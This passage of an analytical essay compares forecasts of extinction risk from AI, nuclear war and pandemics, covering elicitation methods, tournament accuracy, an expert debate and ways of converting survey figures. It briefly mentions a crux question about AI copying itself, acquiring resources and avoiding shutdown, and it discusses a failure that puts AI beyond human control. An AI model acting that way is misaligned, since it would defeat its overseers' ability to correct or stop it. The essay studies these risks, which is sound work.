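In one method the institute was testing, researchers ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. Karger demonstrated something similar by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so one example reduced her error from at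 least 20-fold to 1.4-fold. The example raised her estimate, whereas the graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing theirs.

That example involved one person and one question. Pavel Atanasov, who works with Karger, is leading a large experiment on how to ask such questions, and Karger said its early results showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold up. Even if examples help people forecast deaths from bee stings, they may not help with AI catastrophes, which have no historical record. Karger hopes to progress to the harder cases through questions such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now, for which past data are useful but less reliable.

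Comparisons also depend on the wording of the question. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, found that the outcome people predict may not be the one they consider most likely, because they also consider its absolute likelihood when predicting. All causes of extinction are unlikely by most estimates, so a pollster who wants a ranking should ask which is more likely rather than which one people expect.

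Pinsent suggested asking people to choose a range first, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, a person who puts extinction from all biological risks at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% has attributed four-fifths of the biological risk to natural causes. Someone who finds that surprising can change one of the figures. This check is especially useful for rankings because it makes people look at the ratios.

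A different scale might also help. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposes describing a probability *p* by −log₁₀(*p*), so each extra point means a tenfold smaller chance. An event that is certain scores 0, having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, and being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4. On this scale, the graduates' estimates moved from 1.7 to 7.5 for AI and from 1.3 to 7.2 for all causes. Ritchie intended the scale for explaining scientific results to the public, and offered no evidence about whether people would use it well for their own estimates.

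### Insensitivity to the number of deaths

People can also misjudge a probability by paying too little attention to what it is about. In a study from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some people read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by only a tenth.

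This study measured what people would pay, not how likely they thought something was. People may have named the sum they usually give to a good cause, which wouldn't mean they had misjudged anything about the birds. But estimates of the probability of extinction could be insensitive to scale in the same way.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested a related kind of insensitivity with 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among other participants, who first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5%.

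The comparison with the city lowered the threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but a strict count of expected deaths would lower it far more. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. By that count, someone who would make a 50% risk to the city the top priority should do the same for a 0.006% risk to humanity. People may reasonably reject this way of setting priorities, so the high thresholds aren't necessarily mistakes. But the drop to 9.5% shows that they were not settled views. The comparison had no detectable effect on how people ranked extinction against issues such as health care and education.

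Estimates of the probability itself also changed without any new evidence about the dangers. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues trained some of their 568 American participants for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply an event's probability by its consequences. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. The training included an unlikely but deadly volcanic eruption, which may have made people more comfortable with small numbers.

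Tournament forecasters may not distinguish extinction from slightly smaller death tolls. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require the death of 99.99994% of today's 8 billion people. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo suspected that many forecasters were instead thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors. He proposed asking about several death tolls in between. If the answers barely changed between 99% and 99.99994%, the extinction figures would mostly reflect the risk of smaller disasters. That could affect the rank of nuclear war, which forecasters thought might spare people in remote places.

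A later study of nuclear risk suggests that this concern extends to superforecasters. Its superforecasters gave a median chance of 1% that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's superforecasters had given a median chance of 1.83% that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people by 2050. The larger disaster can't be more likely than the smaller one over nearly the same period. The forecasts came from different people at different times, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a reader can't consistently accept both medians.

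### Insensitivity to time

Kahneman and Tetlock looked for the same insensitivity in forecasts about time. They asked how likely the Assad government in Syria was to fall within three months or within six, a test Tetlock describes in his 2015 book *Superforecasting*.

| | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure implied by a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
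| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column gives the figures for a constant risk, with the same danger in the second three months as in the first. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that a government that survived the first three months would be almost safe for the next three. The superforecasters came much closer to the constant-risk figure. These were fairly large probabilities over a few months, so their success doesn't show they could do the same with a risk of 0.01% over several decades.

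*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* allows a similar check for human extinction. Its 395 participants estimated the chance of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. If the risk per century is a constant *p*, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/100). The table shows the results of this formula with *p* set first to the median 100-year answer and then to the mean.

| Period | Median answer | Constant risk fitted to the median | Mean answer | Constant risk fitted to the mean |
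|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 2.5% | 8% | 8.3% |
| 100 years | 5% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 500 years | 20% | 23% | 29% | 58% |

The medians are fairly close to what a constant risk would imply. The largest difference is for the first 50 years, where people gave less than half the implied figure. Taken literally, the medians imply a 1% risk in the first half-century, about 4% in the second, and then about 4% in each century after that. People may believe the most dangerous period lies 50 to 100 years away, perhaps because of climate change or new technology, or they may have just picked round numbers.

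The means look far less coherent, since 29% is only half of the 58% that a constant risk implies. But the mean can fall short even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one of five people believes in a constant risk of 80% per century and the other four believe there is no risk. The mean is 16% for one century. Over five centuries, the first person's estimate rises to almost 100%, but the mean reaches only 20% because the other four still say zero. The median doesn't have this problem, because if everyone believed in some constant risk, the same person would be in the middle for every period and the medians would follow the formula.

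Medians can fit together well even if individual participants were inconsistent. The same people answered all three questions, so they may have adjusted their later answers to fit the first, which would make them seem more sensitive to time than they are. Because the order was random, researchers could check this by comparing only each person's first answer. If people who started with 500 years gave about the same figure as those who started with 50, the apparent coherence would come from seeing the questions together.

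Participants were fairly confident in their answers, with a median rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 80 for the 50-year estimate and 57 for the 500-year one. Yet 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. They may have been confident that extinction was unlikely without being confident in the particular number.

Like other coherence checks, this one can't show which level of risk is right. Someone who estimates 5% for a century and about 2.5% for 50 years passes, and so does someone who estimates 1 in 15 million for a century and 1 in 30 million for 50 years.

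## What accuracy checks and debate say about whose ranking to trust

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed that AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. For catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, experts ranked AI first, while superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first. Averaging the two groups' medians equally puts the chance of such a catastrophe at about 7% for AI and 6% for nuclear weapons. AI stays first as long as the experts get at least a third of the weight, so the order depends on how much a reader trusts each group.

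Researchers have looked for reasons to trust one group more than the other by scoring the forecasts that can now be checked and by having members of both groups debate each other for two months.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

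| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

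Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

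The experts therefore expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two climate technologies. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the one that did. If so, the experts' better results on AI are weaker evidence that they understand it.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. These experts and the superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

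Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The no-change rule would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

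A reader might begin by thinking that the two groups were equally likely to have the better view of AI progress. If the four AI results were independent, the reader could multiply the probabilities in each column. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would make the reader 98% confident in the experts' view. But similar advances probably lay behind all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5 and the reader's confidence rises only to 72%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to the experts' view of how fast AI is progressing, not to their view of how dangerous it is.

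### Whether faster progress means more danger

Underestimating AI progress is a reason to rank AI higher only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The simplest argument that it does is that researchers would have less time to make powerful AI safe and governments would have less time to regulate it. The superforecasters seemed to accept something like this, because their estimates of extinction risk rose when the organisers asked them to assume that advanced AI would exist by 2070.

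People can expect very capable AI and still think it will probably be safe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 debate between 11 AI sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet by the end of the project, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants.

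The participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would mean a higher risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Those who expected a higher risk saw it as a sign that dangerous systems were coming. Others reasoned that if AI had transformed the economy and people were still alive, they had probably learned to control it.

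Rapid progress can also alarm governments into acting. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.

The effect on AI's rank also depends on how faster AI progress changes the other risks. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some policy reports describe concerns about AI increasing biological risks. If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, faster progress raises the risk from engineered pandemics as well. Which of the two risks ranks higher may then depend on whether a survey counts a pandemic that someone started with AI's help under AI or under engineered pandemics.

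On balance, the benchmark results are a reason to rank AI somewhat higher than the superforecasters did in 2022, mainly because their estimates of extinction risk rose when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. The results don't show how much higher AI should rank. The organisers' question was also about extinction, and superforecasters already ranked AI first among extinction risks.

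### Whether short-run skill carries over to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so participants' accuracy gives little reason to trust the higher estimates of AI risk.

Short-run skill may still matter despite this result. The participants were similar in accuracy, and a trait that barely varies within a group can't explain much of the difference in its members' opinions. The overall score also combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone who predicted AI benchmarks well but carbon capture badly could have a middling score, even though the AI forecasts are more relevant to AI risk.

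Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues for this narrower test in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman suggests that people repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress may not deserve trust when they call AI hype. That seems right for claims about AI's abilities. But many sceptics also rely on the claim that killing everyone would be very hard, even for a powerful AI, which can't be tested by a score on a mathematics exam.

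Professional knowledge of AI doesn't settle whose ranking to trust either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that its participants have no known skill at forecasting in general. It adds that their answers to many questions differ so much that only a limited number can be close to the truth.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but for some of them, one outcome could be much stronger evidence than the other. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% divided by 91%), because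 both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

### Two months of debate

Critics of the tournament suspected that the groups had failed to agree because they hadn't properly heard each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 debate partly to test this, and ran it for eight weeks in April and May.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected their estimates to be above 10%. The organisers recruited this group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the medians are not evidence of what a typical expert believes.

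The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

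| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six were responding to the news about AI policy. Only one cited something like an argument from the debate, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

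Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. A few participants did think the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

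This kind of stubbornness also occurs in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

The debate covered only AI, but its estimates can be compared with the tournament's estimates for nuclear weapons. The sceptics' 0.12% for AI is less than twice the superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons, although the AI figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The concerned group's 20% for AI is about 36 times the nuclear experts' 0.55%. AI ranks first in both comparisons, but in the sceptics' case a modest error in either number could erase its lead.

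### Which evidence would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk from AI if the answer to a question is yes, then if it is no. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

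| Event by 2030 | Concerned (yes / no) | Sceptics (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
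| Weapons or technologies able to cause extinction come closer | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Each group would be strongly influenced by its own peers. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates whatever those researchers concluded. Being swayed by peers may be reasonable, since trusted colleagues would presumably change their minds only after learning something important. But it means that a shift in expert opinion could leave the two sides further apart.

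The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown did most to bring the groups together, but answering it would resolve little of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic, alias Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they didn't, Blake would barely move and Yael would drop to 19.4%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the expected gap shrinks by only about one percentage point.

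A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already averages out at 0.1%. The small changes the sceptics expected in their estimates therefore don't show that they are closed to evidence. Their median risk estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but they gave that only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%.

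The answers to several popular questions would not change the median estimate in either group enough to count as useful evidence: whether AI speeds up American economic growth by 2030, whether it writes academic articles and successful apps, and whether governments require testing before release.

### How the gap shrinks over longer periods

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about milder disasters or allowed more time. The "bad outcomes" in the table are extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

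| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| At least one bad outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| At least one bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100. For the period from 2200 to 3023, the sceptics gave a 20% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group 1%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

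The sceptics expected a long delay even after AI could do most mental work, because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

The gap narrowed partly because the question changed. A world where people are miserable because others misuse AI is very different from one where everybody is dead, and sceptics thought the miserable world somewhat more likely by 2100 than the concerned group did. The ratio between the groups' estimates also has to shrink as the probabilities grow, because if one group says 30%, the other can't give a probability 100 times higher.

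The sceptics' 30% also doesn't mean that they would rank AI first over the next thousand years, because other risks accumulate too. If the superforecasters' 4% risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 continued at the same yearly rate, it would reach about 40% over a thousand years. The two figures describe different outcomes, but comparing them shows why a ranking should use the same time span for every risk.

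### Base rates and the burden of proof

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and the two sides disagreed about which cases are similar. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades very unlikely. The concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived. Humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, so a much more capable AI might do the same to humans.

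They also disagreed about whether disaster or survival needs explaining. Sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would all have to go right for it to survive.

Suppose a sceptic lists five steps that must all happen for humanity to go extinct, and gives each a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 0.24%. A concerned person lists five safeguards that must all hold to prevent extinction, and gives each a 95% chance. The chance that all five hold is about 77%, so the risk of extinction is about 23%. The concerned person is far more optimistic about each item but ends up with a risk more than 90 times as high, because they assume that a single failed safeguard is enough to cause extinction, while the sceptic assumes that it takes all five steps.

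This example suggests that the most useful question to investigate is whether safeguards back each other up. The sceptic's model is closer to the truth if people could notice and correct a first failure, while the concerned person's is closer if that failure would put an AI beyond human control. Forecasts of exam scores or economic growth provide little evidence about which is the case.

The sceptics generally wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour before giving much weight to theory, while the concerned group was more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Long arguments without direct evidence are often wrong, as one concerned participant wrote when summarising the sceptics' case. But if the first clear example of the danger is itself a catastrophe, people who wait for examples will act too late.

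A low estimate did not always mean little concern. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both were far too high. On this view, the disagreement about probability matters less for deciding whether to act than for deciding how to divide money between AI and other risks.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these figures should guide governments. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only with past cases, a reliable theory, or a personal judgement backed by a record of accuracy.

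Astronomers can use both past cases and theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a very large one occurs. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is nothing comparable for AI. We can't tell from past industrial revolutions and animal extinctions whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

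That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can support it for events this rare. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million danger becomes 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second forecaster is wrong on only one event in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a trillion forecasts under the squared-error rule, and about a hundred million under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

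Ordinary tournament scores can't reveal exaggerated small risks, but researchers could detect the exaggeration by asking only about very rare events. For example, a forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated dangers whose true probabilities are one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about ten of the dangers should happen, so seeing none would be very strong evidence that the forecasts were too high. The harder problem is that forecasters who are accurate about lightning or plane crashes may not be accurate about AI.

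Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule can also push estimates up, because forecasters receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them aside. They think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI development, because restrictions limit people's freedom.

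That is a defensible principle for making laws, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low or a reason to rank AI below nuclear war. A reader of the essay objected that if the probability is so uncertain, no one can be confident that restricting AI would "likely" increase existential risk, as the essay claims.

The range of estimates supports their doubts about the level of risk. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the median superforecaster's 0.38%, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. An AI expert therefore isn't necessarily more worried than a typical superforecaster.

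In the tournament's first 38 results, specialists did about as well as superforecasters overall and better on AI. These results count against one claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, which says that anyone who uses the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' because research has found specialists to be worse at forecasting.

### Rankings without numbers

Hickman replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the risk as "negligible", a claim about its size that readers will interpret differently. They also note in their essay that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, which is already a ranking with alien invasions near the bottom. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris about hearings in the American Congress, where speakers assume that AI risk is large enough to discuss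 but rarely say how large they think it is.

If a government spends $9 million on tracking asteroids and $1 million on AI safety, it has likewise judged where money does more good, even if nobody has written down a probability. That judgement may depend on costs and the chance of success as well as on risk, so the split doesn't reveal an exact ranking. Still, critics can examine an estimate more easily when it is stated.

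Hickman goes further, arguing that many speculative cases for a large risk can matter more to a decision than a solid case for a tiny risk. This is true if the speculative cases are at least partly independent, but having many of them adds little if they all repeat the same few arguments.

Hickman also defends tracking how estimates change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some news articles still predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This forecast was more useful than vague language. But forecasters could follow troop movements, and they learned the answer within three months. A rising estimate for extinction from AI may reflect new evidence or just a change of mood, and nobody can check it in the same way.

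Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and of AI's effects on jobs or military spending. They also favour policies that would do some good whether the risk is high or negligible. These policies reduce the need for an exact probability, but a government that can't afford all of them still has to choose among them.

### Taleb and Tetlock on rare events

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and co-authors attack superforecasting more broadly, calling it a "masquerade" because it uses contests about ordinary events to assess extreme ones. They are concerned with what statisticians call fat tails. War deaths have fat tails because one war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined, whereas adding one person to a crowd of 1,000 hardly changes the average height. A forecaster can therefore be right about nearly every small conflict and still miss the deadliest war.

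Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that their tournaments were never meant to estimate such extremes. The organisers had picked questions for which experts put the chance of a yes between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their methods may lose all their power as events become rarer, and say nobody knows at what point that happens. Tetlock and the tournament's other organisers had made a similar concession in Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper, which calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of making useful forecasts of existential risk.

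Tetlock and his co-authors make their strongest reply to Taleb's alternative, which is to take precautions against any danger that could ruin the whole system, even if that means many false alarms. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and his co-authors ask how anyone can identify the frivolous claims without judging how likely the claimed dangers are. Without that judgment, a vivid enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

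In their example, based on earlier tournament data, a government wants an alarm to sound for 84% of real threats. If it relies on superforecasters, the alarm will also sound for 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% if it relies on ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms, but the government still has to decide how many it will tolerate, and Taleb's argument is mostly about that decision.

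Taleb and Tetlock may each be right about different parts of a ranking. Taleb's argument is a good reason to take precautions against AI, nuclear war and pandemics, even if each seems unlikely. It gives no way to decide which should get the first billion dollars. Tetlock's work addresses that kind of choice, but its evidence comes from events far more common than these catastrophes.

### Newer panels and AI forecasters

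The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters to make regular forecasts about AI. On one of its questions, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did, reversing the pattern of 2022. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on a test of forecasting by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

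Superforecasters therefore don't always expect slower AI progress than experts do, so adjusting all their AI forecasts upwards because of the 2022 results would be a mistake. Forecasting is also their own specialty, so the people who knew the field best again expected the fastest change in it, as the climate experts did with hydrogen.

ForecastBench is a newer source of scored forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public at first ranked second to superforecasters on it, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as AI systems improved. The paper still placed AI below the best human forecasters. According to *The copier line*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own reading of 2026 scores is that the leading AI systems and superforecasters are now roughly level. The same analysis found that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market prices they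 had been shown, so most would have scored better by copying the price.

These scores come from questions that resolve fairly soon, so they have the same limits as the tournament's first 38 results. But AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so it would be practical to test them on the very rare events that human tournaments leave out. A system that proved accurate on those would be a more credible judge of small probabilities than anyone now. Its ranking of AI against nuclear war might still not be independent evidence, because it would probably have learned from text that includes Ord's table and the tournament's medians.

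## Combining separate surveys and forecasts into one ranking

Few studies have surveyed the same people about AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Anyone ranking these risks from larger or more specialised surveys usually has to take the figure for each risk from a different study. Those studies rarely cover the same kind of disaster, the same period or the same sort of respondents.

### Surveys that each cover one risk

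A common source for AI is the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its organisers randomly assigned each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
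| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question, but the more specific wording may have made disaster seem more likely (an unpacking effect). The means differ by only a fifth, so the doubling may also reflect a tendency to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. A ranking that uses the median from the loss-of-control question starts with twice as much AI risk as one that uses the median from the general question.

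The medians for the first two questions were the same in 2022. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, when it published an *FAQ* about its methods.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on nuclear war. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

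The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters thought a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

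Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't pass that test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025, so a reader who trusts these experts has a reason to use 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But after such an early pass, the experts might also decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

### Converting the figures to a common basis

The medians from these surveys are 5% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 0.3% for an epidemic, but they cover periods of 100 years, about 20 years and one year. If the yearly risk is a constant *h*, the risk over *T* years is:

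p(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Reversing the formula gives the yearly risk from a longer forecast: h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). The nuclear experts' 5% over 20 years becomes 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26% a year. Over a century, that yearly risk compounds to about 23%. Multiplying 5% by five would give 25%, which is slightly too high because it counts centuries with two nuclear catastrophes twice.

The table starts with the published medians and makes them more comparable one step at a time. All figures below the first row are for 20 years.

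| Basis of comparison | AI | Nuclear war | Human-made epidemic | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians as published | 5% | 5% | 0.3% | AI and nuclear tied, epidemic last |
| Same time span | 1.0% | 5% | 5.8% | Epidemic, nuclear, AI |
| Same time span and death toll | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% | AI, nuclear, epidemic |
| Same time span, death toll and respondents | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | Nuclear, AI, epidemic |

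Putting the forecasts on the same time span moves the epidemic from last place to first. But the second row still compares an epidemic that kills 100,000 people with a nuclear war that kills 10 million and with humanity going extinct or losing control of its future.

No formula converts a forecast for one death toll into a forecast for another, because the conversion depends on how often each kind of disaster gets much worse. The last two rows therefore use forecasts from the 2022 tournament, whose participants estimated how likely each cause was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third row uses forecasts from specialists in each risk, and the fourth uses forecasts from superforecasters, who judged all three risks.

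Each of the three risks ranks first in at least one row. The last row is the fairest comparison, but it reflects what superforecasters believed in 2022, and they turned out to have underestimated AI progress.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same every year. This works fairly well for the specialists' nuclear forecasts. Their 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 implies about 9% by 2100, and they forecast 8%. It works badly for AI. Hadshar gives the AI experts' median as 0.35% by 2030, which implies about 3% by 2100, but they forecast 12%. They expected most of the danger to come later, with more capable systems. Extending both 2030 forecasts to 2100 this way would rank nuclear war well above AI, although the specialists' own forecasts for 2100 had AI first.

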